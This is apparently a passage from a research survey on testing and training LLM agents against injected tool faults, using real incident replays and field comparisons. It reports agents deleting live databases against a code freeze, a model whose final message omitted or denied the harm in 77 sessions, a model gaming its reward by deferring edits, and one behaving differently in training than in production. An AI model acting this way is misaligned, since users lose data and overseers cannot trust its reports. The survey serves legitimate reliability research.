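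An altered command often fails with a syntax error, but the log shows only the correct original command and the error, not the alteration. Yang and colleagues tested whether language models could work out the cause from such logs, using 102 visible failures whose cause two human annotators agreed on. The delivery path had caused 56 of them. A judge that read the whole log at once attributed 97 failures (95.1%) to the model and none to the path. Two other judging procedures attributed many failures to the path, but their agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance.

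The researchers sampled separately from each cause that their method had identified, so the 56 in 102 isn't an estimate of how often the path is at fault. Across all the sessions, they counted 426 Bash and Python syntax errors and traced 306 of them to the path, which gives a better estimate of the rate.

A developer who trusted the judge would record these errors as the model's mistakes. They might then inject a syntax error that clears once the agent rewrites its command, which would teach the agent to rewrite correct commands. The agent should instead send the same command another way, for example in a file. Developers can label such errors correctly only if they log both what the agent sent and what each tool received.

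Where a layer had merged pairs of backslashes in a command, the altered command ran without any reported error in 535 of 663 cases. Injectors that only change what a tool returns usually leave this fault out, because the command is altered before the tool runs. The closest match is the blocked update in the tests by He and colleagues, where the tool reports a change it never made.

How often commands change also depends heavily on the operating system. On Linux, none of the 161,214 Codex commands from two outside developers changed. A frequency table from one company's Windows machines would be wrong for another company running the same agent on Linux.

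Existing labels can also omit a cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) searched the text of 184 failed runs in Who&When, a public collection. Human annotators had marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. In 26 of the 58 runs in the collection's hand-crafted part (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these 25 failures and other agents for the remaining 21.

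These runs are attempts at benchmark questions, and all the crashes come from a single multi-agent system. The other 126 runs in the collection come from a different system and contain none. The 45% therefore can't be used to estimate how common such crashes are in production. But it shows that one defect in the software around a model can account for a large share of a set of failures, even when those failures are labeled with other causes.

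Wang, Wen and colleagues also had a language model trace 95 failed runs, most of them from the same collection, to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Only 8 began with a fault in a tool or an external system, the kind that injectors usually imitate. In 65, an agent had made a bad decision or stated something as fact without establishing it. The researchers did not have people check how reliable these labels are, so the counts are rough. If production failures are similar, training on tool faults directly addresses only a small part of them, and handling the rest depends on whether the agent has learned to check its own beliefs.

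The same analysis gives a reason to distrust labels that describe only the symptom. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs whose failures had begun in five different ways. Some verifiers had approved an invented fact and others had checked an answer to the wrong task, so a developer couldn't tell from the label which fault to inject.

An error in a log may not be the reason a task failed. *StateMirror* (2026) found hallucinated tool calls, which rest on a false assumption about the environment, in 46.6% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

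Automated labels of behaviour are also unstable. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had two language models sort 216 runs into categories such as retry loops, drift from the goal, and fabrication. These were runs with injected faults, not production traces. The two judges chose the same category for 67% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

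$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges reached 0.58, which implies chance agreement of about 21%. When they compared each final answer with the known correct one and sorted the runs into correct answers, fabricated answers and honestly reported failures, they agreed on 94% of runs and kappa rose to 0.91. Production logs seldom come with a known answer, but developers can still prefer labels that they can check against a record, such as a status code or the state of a booking.

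### Unmatched errors and distance between mixes

Software engineers have compared injected faults with real ones since the 1990s, and the same methods suit agents. As Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2020) recount in *ProFIPy*, Chillarege and colleagues studied failures of IBM operating systems and databases at customers' sites. Christmansson and Chillarege then proposed injecting faults in the proportions found in the field. Madeira and colleagues wanted a list of fault types that would work without field data from the system under test, so they looked for bugs that recurred across open-source projects. The 13 types they listed covered 60% of the bugs in their sample.

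A developer can calculate the same unmatched share for an agent's fault injector. Of the errors that Dong and colleagues logged, 19% (missing resources, network errors and other execution errors) match none of the nine fault types that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues injected into their shop. The unmatched share is 47% for the injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

These figures depend on how strictly the developer matches recorded errors to injected faults. The unmatched share is 19% if an invalid argument counts as a match for schema drift, since both produce an error about the fields in a call. It rises to 29% if they don't match, on the grounds that an invalid argument is the agent's mistake, whereas schema drift is a change in the tool. A stricter developer would also require the same persistence, effect on stored data and correct response.

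To compare frequencies, a developer can add up the differences between two mixes and halve the result:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of family $i$ among real errors, $q_i$ is its share among injected ones, and $d$ is the proportion of injected faults that would have to change family to reproduce the real mix. Measured against the logged errors, $d$ is 0.29 for the equal shares and 0.56 for the injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Part of the larger distance arises because that injector is meant to test recovery from transient errors. Another 0.10 comes from its partial, unreadable and empty results, which have no matching family in the log.

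Labelling errors limit what we can conclude from such a distance. If two judges disagree on a third of cases, as in the test by Kaynar and colleagues, their tables for the same log could be as much as 0.33 apart, which is more than the distance between the logged errors and the equal shares.

Neither measure captures differences within a family, such as wording or timing. To detect those, a developer can train a classifier to tell injected traces from real ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a classifier given only the fault family can reach at most $(1+d)/2$, which is 64% for the equal shares and 78% for the other injector. If a classifier given the whole trace does much better than this, the injected and real traces differ in more than their mix of families.

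Each difference the classifier finds between injected and recorded errors is worth examining, because the agent may have learned from it too. If the classifier relies on the exact wording of a rate-limit message, or on errors always occurring on the first call, it has found a pattern created by the injector. It may also rely on irrelevant details, such as dates or customer names, so the developer should first remove these and match the tasks and tools in the two sets.

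Kaynar and colleagues avoid some artificial cues by letting the real system produce the fault. In their test environment, a permission error occurs because the operating system has actually denied access to a file, and access stays denied when the agent retries. A classifier would find little in the wording of such an error to distinguish it from one recorded in production. But even if a classifier did no better than chance, that wouldn't show that two faults are equivalent, because identical timeout messages can follow a booking that went through and one that didn't.

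### Reweighting gains by fault type

If a developer knows the mix of faults in production, they can estimate what training would be worth there by weighting the gain on each fault type:

$$\text{expected gain} = \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gain on type $i$ and $w_i$ is that type's share of production faults. The gains come from Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, who found that training added between 1.0 points (garbled responses) and 12.5 points (schema drift) to the success rate of an agent that already had the memory. The table applies different weights to those nine gains.

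| Mix of faults | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of all nine types | 6.7 points |
| The shop injector's own mix | 6.4 points |
| Invented: 50% garbled responses, 30% server errors, 20% timeouts | 2.7 points |
| Invented: 50% schema drift, 30% refused credentials, 20% altered numbers | 11.4 points |

For the mix dominated by garbled responses, the gain is $0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 3.6 + 0.2 \times 5.6 = 2.7$. The same training produces a gain about four times as large under the mix dominated by schema drift. Both mixes are invented, but they show that a single average gain is a poor guide to the gain in a real deployment.

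The errors logged by Dong and colleagues give less arbitrary weights, though these still come from benchmarks. Matching the families by name, and counting invalid arguments as schema drift, leaves 19% of the errors unmatched. The expected gain is 5.5 points if training doesn't help with the unmatched errors, and 6.8 points if it helps with them as much as with the rest.

All of these estimates assume that a gain on an injected fault carries over in full to the real fault of the same name. That is doubtful for the three types with the largest gains (refused credentials, schema drift and altered numbers), because retrying the call often clears them in the shop injector but seldom in production. If the gains on those three types came entirely from retrying and vanished in production, the 11.4 points would fall to zero, and the estimate from the logged errors would fall from 5.5 to 2.4.

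The calculation also treats each task as having one fault. A shop conversation can contain up to five random faults, so a gain credited to timeouts may partly reflect better handling of a server error in the same conversation. The injector also disturbs 40% of calls, while faults in production may be less frequent. If only one production task in five contains a fault, and training makes no difference to the others, the gain over all tasks is a fifth as large, falling from 2.7 points to 0.5 and from 11.4 to 2.3.

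Sampling error is larger when a mix concentrates on a few types, because the errors in the individual estimates cancel less. If each of the nine gains had an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error would be 1 point for the equal mix and about 1.8 points for either invented mix.

Weighting faults by frequency alone treats all failures as equally bad. In Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs with injected faults, covering four agents and 30 tasks, the type of fault affected how the agents failed. They gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% of runs where the system refused permission. When refused permission, they reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. A developer who cares most about confident wrong answers should give partial data more weight than its frequency suggests, and should reweight the change in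 these answers separately from the change in success.

### Whether an injected fault predicts the real one

Two faults can look alike but require different responses, so software engineers also compare faults by their effects. In *IBIR*, Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues (2020) used bug reports to choose where to inject bugs and reversed common bug-fixing patterns to create them. They tested whether the injected bugs were good substitutes for 157 real ones. They call an injected bug *coupled* with a real bug if every test that detects the injected bug also detects the real one. With 100 injected bugs for each real bug, their method produced coupled bugs for 36% of the real ones, compared with less than 1% for ordinary random changes to the code.

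Their result is encouraging for injectors built from bug reports, but 64% of the real bugs still had no coupled substitute after 100 attempts at each. Starting from a real report, as Zhou and colleagues did for their fault types, is therefore weak evidence that the injected fault will behave like the original.

Injected faults need to cause realistic kinds of failure, as well as a realistic rate of failure. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared a rule-based injector with two language models that wrote bugs for OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. On 37 functions that all three had altered, the rule-based bugs caused visible failures in 19 runs and the two models' bugs in 18 and 22. But on the 20 of those functions that belong to OpenStack's computing service, the rule-based bugs caused one crash at start-up and seven silent failures. The first model's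 bugs caused six crashes and two silent failures, and the second model's caused five crashes and four silent failures. The study shows that injectors with similar failure rates can cause quite different kinds of failure, but it can't show which mix is more realistic because it didn't compare them with failures in the field.

For agents, an injected fault would be coupled with a real one if every agent that handles the injected fault also handles the real one. An injected timeout that always stops the booking from going through isn't coupled with a real timeout that occurs after the booking has gone through, because an agent that always retries will handle the first but book twice in the second. A developer can't establish coupling from logs alone, since each trace records what one agent did in one failure. The developer has to test several agents on the real failure and see which ones handle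 it.

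## Replaying real incidents

An incident replay can take three forms, and a developer can use all three on the same incident. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when the customer had forbidden changes. According to the public report, which Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recount in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared one database.

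### Why playing back the log fails

Replaying the recorded results of an incident works as a test only while the new agent issues the same commands as the original one. Suppose Replit had logged every command and result, and a new agent given the same task received the next recorded result after each command. If it opened a settings file that the first agent never read, the log would have no result to return. If it first pointed its tests at a temporary database, the recorded results would describe a deletion that hadn't happened. An agent that handles the situation better has to depart from the recording at some point, after which the recorded results no longer apply.

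Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, demonstrate the problem with six small incidents that they built using simulated models. In one, a trading tool treats a dollar amount as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock instead of about $1,000. A test that replayed every recorded result gave both the faulty tool and the corrected tool a failing result, because neither tool ran. When the tests replayed only the first model reply and ran the rest live, they distinguished faulty code from corrected code in all six incidents.

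The replay software stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording. This suits its purpose of testing changes to the code around a model, but not comparing agents, because fault training may change how often an agent retries, and a different number of retries would stop the replay.

The three forms of incident replay deal with this problem differently:

| Form | What the developer needs | What it preserves | What it loses |
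|---|---|---|---|
| Score only the next action | The log up to the failure | The real history, word for word | Everything after that action |
| Restore the state and continue live | A snapshot, or a way to recreate one | The real situation and the effects of later actions | What the new agent would have done earlier |
| Rebuild the incident | A sufficiently detailed report | The whole task, from its first step | Original details missing from the report |

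### Scoring only the next action

In the Replit case, the developer would cut the log just before the command that deleted the data, give the new agent everything up to that point, and record its next command without running it. The test needs no database, and the new agent sees exactly what the first agent saw.

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* applies this idea to chat. The researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last response and have a new model write another. They count how often the new responses contain each kind of misbehaviour, then repeat the count on real traffic after release. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they tested this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing any real data. In that test, they predicted the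 direction of change correctly 92% of the time for misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Single responses in real contexts can therefore predict some behaviour in real use, but this result covers misbehaviour in conversation, not recovery from tool failures.

Recovery is harder to judge from one action. An agent that next reads the database settings has neither caused harm nor avoided it. One that retries a refused request might then stop or try ten more times. The method works best when a single action causes the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 sessions in which agents had caused harm, some of them under attack, and had the same model choose its action five more times at the point of the first harmful step. Only 14 of the harmful steps were slips that the model seldom repeated.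 The choice was usually stable enough for a developer to measure whether training had changed it.

Few people can run such tests on real records. Because user conversations are private, OpenAI notes, outside evaluators generally can't get them.

### Restoring the state and continuing live

A developer who has a snapshot of the files, the database and the conversation from just before the deletion can let the new agent continue from there with working tools. The agent can then investigate, ask for permission or make things worse, and the developer can check the database at the end. This form of replay can't show whether the new agent would have got into that situation, so an agent that would have moved its tests to a separate database an hour earlier gets no credit for it.

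Without a snapshot, the developer can recreate the state by rerunning the recorded commands. *VERSE* (2026) does this for coding agents, so that every result comes from the environment and not from the log, and then lets the agent continue. Before injecting a fault into a successful run, it replays the run unchanged and requires that the replay still solve the task. Without this check, a developer could mistake the effect of a flawed reconstruction for an effect of the fault.

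The record may also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines 2,334 public records of agents handling airline customers. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grading program. Rerunning the listed actions reproduced the recorded score in 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two relevant actions. Removing the grading program's actions first raised this to 92%.

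Often the log is all that remains, and the developer has to infer the original files from it. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the workspaces of coding-agent users this way. They ran the original tool calls in each reconstruction, and a language model rated from 0 to 1 how closely each result matched the recorded one. The average was 0.92, and 82.6% of the workspaces were judged acceptable. But the score covers only the calls the original agent made. A file that agent never opened could be missing or wrong without lowering the score, and a more careful agent might open it.

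### Holding every response constant except one

AgentCheck, a tool by Mazumder and Lia, replays a clean run with one response altered. It saves each response with the tool's name and the call's arguments and position, and reuses it only when the agent makes a matching call. Once the agent departs from the recording, its later calls go to the live tools. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios with the same saved responses, every pass or fail verdict stayed the same, so differences between runs are unlikely to be noise.

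The 120 scenarios use invented faults, ten for each of 12 types. Across five agents, the pass rate was 92% for explicit tool errors and 48% for data that was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. To replay a real incident, a developer could replace the invented response in a scenario with the actual bad response from a production trace, then run an agent with fault training and a control agent on that scenario.

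This works when the incident began with a bad response. In the Replit case, every response could have been correct, because the tests could run as designed and still destroy the data. Changing the text the agent reads about the database wouldn't change which database the tests erase, so to replay that kind of failure the developer has to restore or rebuild the system behind the tools.

### The closest experiment on training

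No published study seems to have trained an agent on injected faults and then tested it on replayed real incidents. The nearest equivalent comes from robotics, where a simulator can restore a scene exactly. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had a robot controller attempt simulated tasks, such as putting a book in a caddy, and saved the scenes in which it failed. A person then took over in some of these scenes and finished the tasks by remote control.

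The researchers trained one copy of the controller on 2,320 of these recoveries. They trained a second copy for the same number of steps on the ordinary demonstrations it had first learned from, and a third on a mixture. Every copy then restarted from the same saved failures, none of which had been used in training. The table shows how often the copies recovered from the 240 failures at the three easier difficulty levels, and how often they succeeded from 437 normal starting positions at all five levels.

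| Controller | Recovery from saved failures | Success from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Trained further on demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Trained on recoveries | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Trained on both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Recovery training gained 29.4 points over the control, with a 95% interval of 17 to 45. Without further training, the original controller recovered from 22% of its own failures when given another try.

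Success from a normal start fell by 30 points, partly because the controller had learned the human operator's slower movements and often ran out of time. A developer who tested only on replayed failures would have missed this loss.

The saved failures came from the same tasks and the same controller as the training failures, and each version came from one training run. The experiment shows that practice on real failures helps with similar real failures. Testing whether injected faults could replace real failures in training would require another version, trained on injected disturbances and restarted from the same scenes. The paper's survey of related work includes REBOOT, a robotics dataset with recoveries from 1,080 injected failures, but REBOOT has no test on failures kept out of training.

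### Rebuilding an incident from a public report

Companies rarely publish their logs, but many incidents have a public report. Wang, Alam and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a group of language-model agents that find such reports, check them against more detailed sources, and write and review test environments based on them. From 253 reports, it produced 108 replications of 96 incidents at $3.28 each, including testing five models. The incidents fall into 38 classes, each defined by a setting, such as coding or payments, and a root cause.

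In the Replit replication, the agent works in an isolated container and has been told that a code freeze is in effect. A user reports that the search in a demo application is broken. According to a file in the project, the preview, test and production versions share one database, and the test setup recreates a table in it. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 production records. A script checks the database afterwards, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm.

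Nearly every replication has a *matched control*, which removes the hazard blamed in the report and leaves everything else alone. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database. The broken search, the code freeze and the reason to run the tests are all still there. The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two harm rates:

$$\tau = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no hazard})$$

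Without the control, harm from the task itself would count as an effect of the hazard. The researchers also run a scripted reckless agent, which must cause harm in the incident version and in none of the controls. In 7 replications, however, no control passed the check that it differed from the incident version only in the hazard.

The five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. These figures include 60 replications that involve an attacker. The other 48 are accidental failures, which are closer to the subject of fault training, and their results are similar:

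| Model | Harm in accidental incidents | Harm in their controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 0% |

ROGUE-AI also reports reproducing the harm in 96 of its 108 replications (89%). At least one of the five current models caused harm in 57 replications (53%), and the other 39 successes came from older or weaker models, or from changes such as giving the agent more turns.

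The 51 replications in which none of the five models failed couldn't show an improvement from fault training. A replication in which some models fail can still be uninformative for a model that doesn't. The models together wiped the records in about half of the Replit sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of 60 repeated sessions. A developer should first run the control agent to see in which incidents it sometimes fails.

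### How these incidents relate to injected faults

Few of the incidents began with a failing tool. Of the 199 that met the criteria for replication, the researchers attributed only 2 to an agent's attempt to recover from an error, and 25 to an agent acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. These 25 resemble silent faults in that no error message warns the agent, but the agent may never see the information it needs unless it looks for it.

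One incident comes close to a silent fault. An agent reorganises a user's documents, some of which are only empty placeholders on the computer for files stored in Apple's iCloud. The agent copies the placeholders, then deletes the originals. GPT-5.6-luna did this in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, no longer did, so an improvement from one model to the next needn't come from fault training.

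In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, a tool result had already shown the hazard, but the agent never mentioned it before acting. In the other 100, the agent would have had to look for the hazard. He et al. made the same distinction for injected faults.

An agent can also cause less harm simply because it does less. When a simulated user had to approve GPT-5.6-luna's actions, the agent caused no harm but completed only 7 of 27 tasks. Without a defence it completed 94 of 234, although the two sets of tasks differed. A study of fault training should therefore report both harm and completed tasks.

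Most of the simulated services are simplified. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) makes a similar point about customer-service agents, noting that tests with mocked tools don't cover delays, stored data and side effects in the real back end. Wang, Alam and colleagues do use a real command line for the incidents in which coding agents destroy data. They also ran ten of these incidents in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and the same models in the researchers' own software did so in 3 and 4 of 30. The similar rates are reassuring, but nearly all the harm came from the iCloud case, so we can learn little from the comparison about the other nine.

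### Synthetic logs from real reports

Incident reports can also be used to test diagnosis alone. For *SLS-BENCH*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) removed duplicates from 343 public reports of system failures, then had a language model select the 90 with the clearest descriptions of the system, symptoms and timeline. A model turned each report into a structured description of the components, the messages they emit, and how those messages change as the failure develops. A program then used this description to generate a log, which averaged about 56,000 lines. The agent under test has to read the log and explain what happened.

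Reports omit most of the details that such a log needs, so the model invents them. To check the result, the researchers compared their logs with Loghub-2.0, a collection of real logs from 14 systems. Message length, the number of variable fields in a message and the variety of values in those fields all matched. Three other properties did not:

- The synthetic logs contain fewer kinds of message, because they leave out parts of the system unrelated to the incident.
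- Their messages are spread more evenly across the kinds, whereas a few kinds dominate real logs.
- The next message is harder to predict from the current one.

The first two differences could make a test easier, since an agent has less irrelevant material to search through. The comparison also can't show whether the failing system would have produced the invented messages, because the real logs come from other systems. It is still a useful check, and developers could apply it to the tool results in a rebuilt incident.

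The agent never acts on the system in SLS-Bench, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent would recover. Its results could help explain those of another replay. If fault training improved recovery in rebuilt incidents but not the agent's explanations of unfamiliar logs, the agent might have learned to react better without getting better at diagnosis.

### Incidents that the model has read about

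Public incident reports may be in a model's training data. An agent trained on reports of the Replit deletion might refuse to run the tests because it recognises the incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, and the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. The five tested models had repeated the mistake in 7 of those 12 and in 48 of the other 96, so recognition made no visible difference. However, 12 cases is a small sample, and a model can learn from a report without being able to name the incident.

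The safer remedy is to use incidents first reported after the model's training data ends. There are enough of these for recent models, because 136 of the 199 eligible incidents date from the first ten months of 2026 and the other 63 from 2025. If the agent with fault training and its control are built on the same model, both were exposed to the same reports, and the main effect may be that both do well, leaving little difference to measure. The comparison is less reliable if the fault training itself included the reports, because then only one agent was exposed to them.

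### Dramatic incidents and invented details

People write more about deleted databases than about agents that quietly gave up on a task. Data loss accounts for 32 of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that caused harm in real use. Press reports can also be wrong. One news outlet blamed an AI agent in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The researchers had to correct 76 of the 253 records.

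A developer with access to production traces can avoid much of this bias by drawing failed tasks at random, including minor failures. Shi and colleagues show that such sampling is practical, though they sampled from requests in general rather than from failures. They collected 20,000 traces at a roughly even daily rate over two months and selected 129 tasks that kept the broad mix of requests. Public incidents are useful for studying rare and serious failures, but average performance on them doesn't estimate performance in ordinary use.

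Incident reports seldom include the earlier conversation or the agent's instructions, so Wang, Alam and colleagues fill these gaps with neutral defaults. To test how much these choices matter, they had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rate of harm was nearly the same, at 11 of 30 sessions compared with 11 of 33, but for 5 of the 11 incidents, the two versions differed in whether the mistake recurred. An average over many rebuilt incidents is therefore more reliable than the result for any one of them. Developers can build several versions of each incident, with different plausible details, and report how much the results vary.

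They should also finalize every version before testing either agent. ROGUE-AI revises replications that produce no harm, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a reported failure is possible. But in a study of training, revising the replications after seeing how the two agents behave could favour one of them.

### Incidents that inspired the injected faults

Fault designers also read incident reports, and if they base an injected fault on one, replaying that incident later is closer to an instance split than to a test on an unforeseen failure. Such overlap can go unnoticed when researchers borrow from each other. For example, Mazumder and Lia adapted 56 of their 120 scenarios from two earlier benchmarks, so nearly half of the scenarios would be familiar to an agent trained on faults from those benchmarks.

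Developers can guard against this by recording the source of every injected fault and excluding from the test any incident with the same cause and correct response, even if it comes from a different report. A simpler safeguard is to use only incidents first reported after both the model's training data ends and the injector is finished. These incidents can't have influenced the model or the injector, although they may still resemble faults that the designers thought of on their own.

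## Field comparisons and the design of a conclusive study

The most direct evidence would come from putting two agents into real use, one trained on injected faults and the other trained for the same length of time without them. The developer would randomly assign each user session to one of the agents and compare how often each succeeds when something goes wrong. Because the failures would be real, the test wouldn't depend on how well an injector imitates production. No developer or deployer appears to have published such a comparison.

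### What developers have published

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran the closest field test. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the company's coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

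A developer can evidently look for effects of a few percent in real use, although the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error and doesn't compare training with and without injected faults. The post also shows how a field measure can mislead. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A fault-trained agent could also look better by avoiding risky work if the developer scored only the tasks the agent tried to finish.

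Results in a simulator may not carry over to real use even when the faults look alike. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Other published accounts offer benchmark scores, success stories or advice. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly by suggesting better tool calls after a wrong one, but its results are benchmark scores. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) covers a 560-billion-parameter model trained partly with injected noise, and its evidence also comes from benchmarks. Zi and Hang of OpenAI present customer success stories from reinforcement learning with live tools, but these do not test fault training. In *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop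 test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, Amazon Web Services recommends injecting failures and turning each production incident into a regression test, but it gives no data on outcomes.

### The nearest controlled experiment

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, with and without faults in a simulated back office, where the agent cancels orders, issues refunds and schedules shipments. Each training run had 19,200 task attempts. In the runs with faults, each eligible call had a 25% chance of a brief error, a rate limit, a lasting outage, an out-of-date result or a cut-off list. Sakib left two types of fault out of training: a missing field, and a timeout reported after the change has gone through, which can make an agent book Bob's flight twice.

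The study's main purpose was to compare two ways of injecting faults. Training reinforces the better of the model's eight attempts at each task, so if the attempts face different faults, training can reward luck. Sakib therefore also trained models using one schedule of faults for all eight attempts.

| Training | No faults | Familiar faults | First try at every change fails | Two unfamiliar types |
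|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without faults (2 runs) | 89.9% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 77.0% |
| Separate faults (3 runs) | 86.5% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 77.2% |
| Shared faults (3 runs) | 87.8% | 66.8% | 72.2% | 79.5% |

Fault training helped most, by 12 to 15 points, in the test where the first attempt at each change to a record fails but a retry can succeed. On unfamiliar fault types it added 0.2 or 2.5 points, and the scores of individual runs overlap with those of runs without faults. A fixed habit of retrying would produce this pattern.

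The evidence is thin, though. Only two runs were trained without faults, and Sakib treats them as a descriptive reference. A transfer ratio also can't be calculated from the results, because no agent trained on the two omitted fault types. With separate faults, the robustness gap on those types shrank from 12.9 points to 9.3, but almost entirely because the agent did worse when no faults were present.

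### Which agents to compare

A conclusive study needs more than a fault-trained agent and a control. Each arm below removes a different rival explanation for the result.

| Arm | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | Fault training only preserved an ability that ordinary training damages |
| Trained without faults, with equal compute | The agent improved through practice with the tasks and tools |
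| The same agent, with a neutral reminder during the test | The agent only needed another turn |
| Trained on faults, with some types left out | The agent did well on those types because it had practised them |
| Trained on all the fault types | The omitted types are ones that no such training improves |
| Trained on real traces | No training could have helped, or the test couldn't detect the benefit |

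The base model matters because a fault-trained agent can beat one trained without faults while hardly improving on the model both started from, as Zhou and colleagues' results showed.

Equal compute is hard to arrange. Faults lengthen tasks, so agents given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of compute. They can also get different amounts of feedback. When all eight attempts at a task earn the same reward, that group of attempts provides no signal for training. In Sakib's experiment this happened in more than half of the groups without faults and about 13% of those with separate faults, so the fault-trained agents had about twice as many usable groups. Some of the differences in reward were due to luck, so not all of them were useful. Developers should report attempts, tokens processed and usable groups for every arm.

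The arms also need the same training method. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, models trained by reinforcement learning scored above 0.86 on a measure of how actively they explored after a redirected tool call, while models trained by imitation scored near zero. If the fault-trained agent used one of these methods and the control used the other, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the method.

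The arm trained on real traces gives an approximate upper bound because those traces come from the same services as the field test. The fault-trained arm could still do better, since real traces may contain few successful recoveries and an injector can supply thousands. If neither arm beats the control, the developer has learned little about injected faults in particular.

Before any field test, agents in every arm should take the same tests on new instances of the training faults, fault types omitted from training, and incidents dated after both the training data and the injector were finalized. Replaying those incidents can reveal serious harm before it affects users. Every field session takes place after training, so the field comparison needs no separate split by date.

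### The neutral reminder

Giving an agent advice also gives it another chance to act, and that chance may be what helps. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026; not the Gupta of ReliabilityBench) separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the extra chance. The agents worked in an isolated copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and check the result, while an injector caused rate limits, server errors and other faults.

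When an agent tried to finish before completing every step, it received one of two messages. The guided message listed the unfinished steps and gave advice, such as reporting the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The neutral message only told the agent to take another turn.

An early experiment with GPT-4o mini ran each policy 144 times. The agent succeeded in 44 runs with neither message, 72 with one automatic retry, 89 with the guided message and 93 with the neutral one. Without the neutral control, a developer would have concluded that the advice in the guided message doubled the success rate.

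The main comparison used new tasks and three models. Compared with the neutral reminder, advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 points, left GPT-4.1 mini's unchanged and raised GPT-4.1's by 1.06 points. GPT-4o mini failed with advice and succeeded without it in 20 pairs of runs, all involving rate limits. In each of the 20 failed runs, after receiving the guided message, the agent called no more tools and reported that it couldn't finish. The instruction to report blocked steps may have caused this, but Gupta couldn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

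A study of fault training can use the same control by giving the neutral reminder to the agent trained without faults. If that agent then matches the fault-trained one, fault training may have taught little more than to keep going. The reminder isn't completely neutral, because the agent can infer from it that the work isn't finished. Sending it after some completed tasks too would remove that clue.

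### Harm on tasks without faults

All six of Sakib's fault-trained models did worse on fault-free tasks than both models trained without faults. The average loss was 3.4 points with separate faults and 2.1 with shared ones. Suppose 3% of real sessions meet a fault and every session matters equally. To make up for a 3.4-point loss in the other 97%, the agent would have to gain

$$\frac{0.97 \times 3.4}{0.03} \approx 110 \text{ points}$$

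on the faulted sessions, which is impossible. The 2.1-point loss would require a gain of 68 points. Faulted sessions can matter more than others, for example when a bad recovery charges a customer twice, but the developer should then state how much more.

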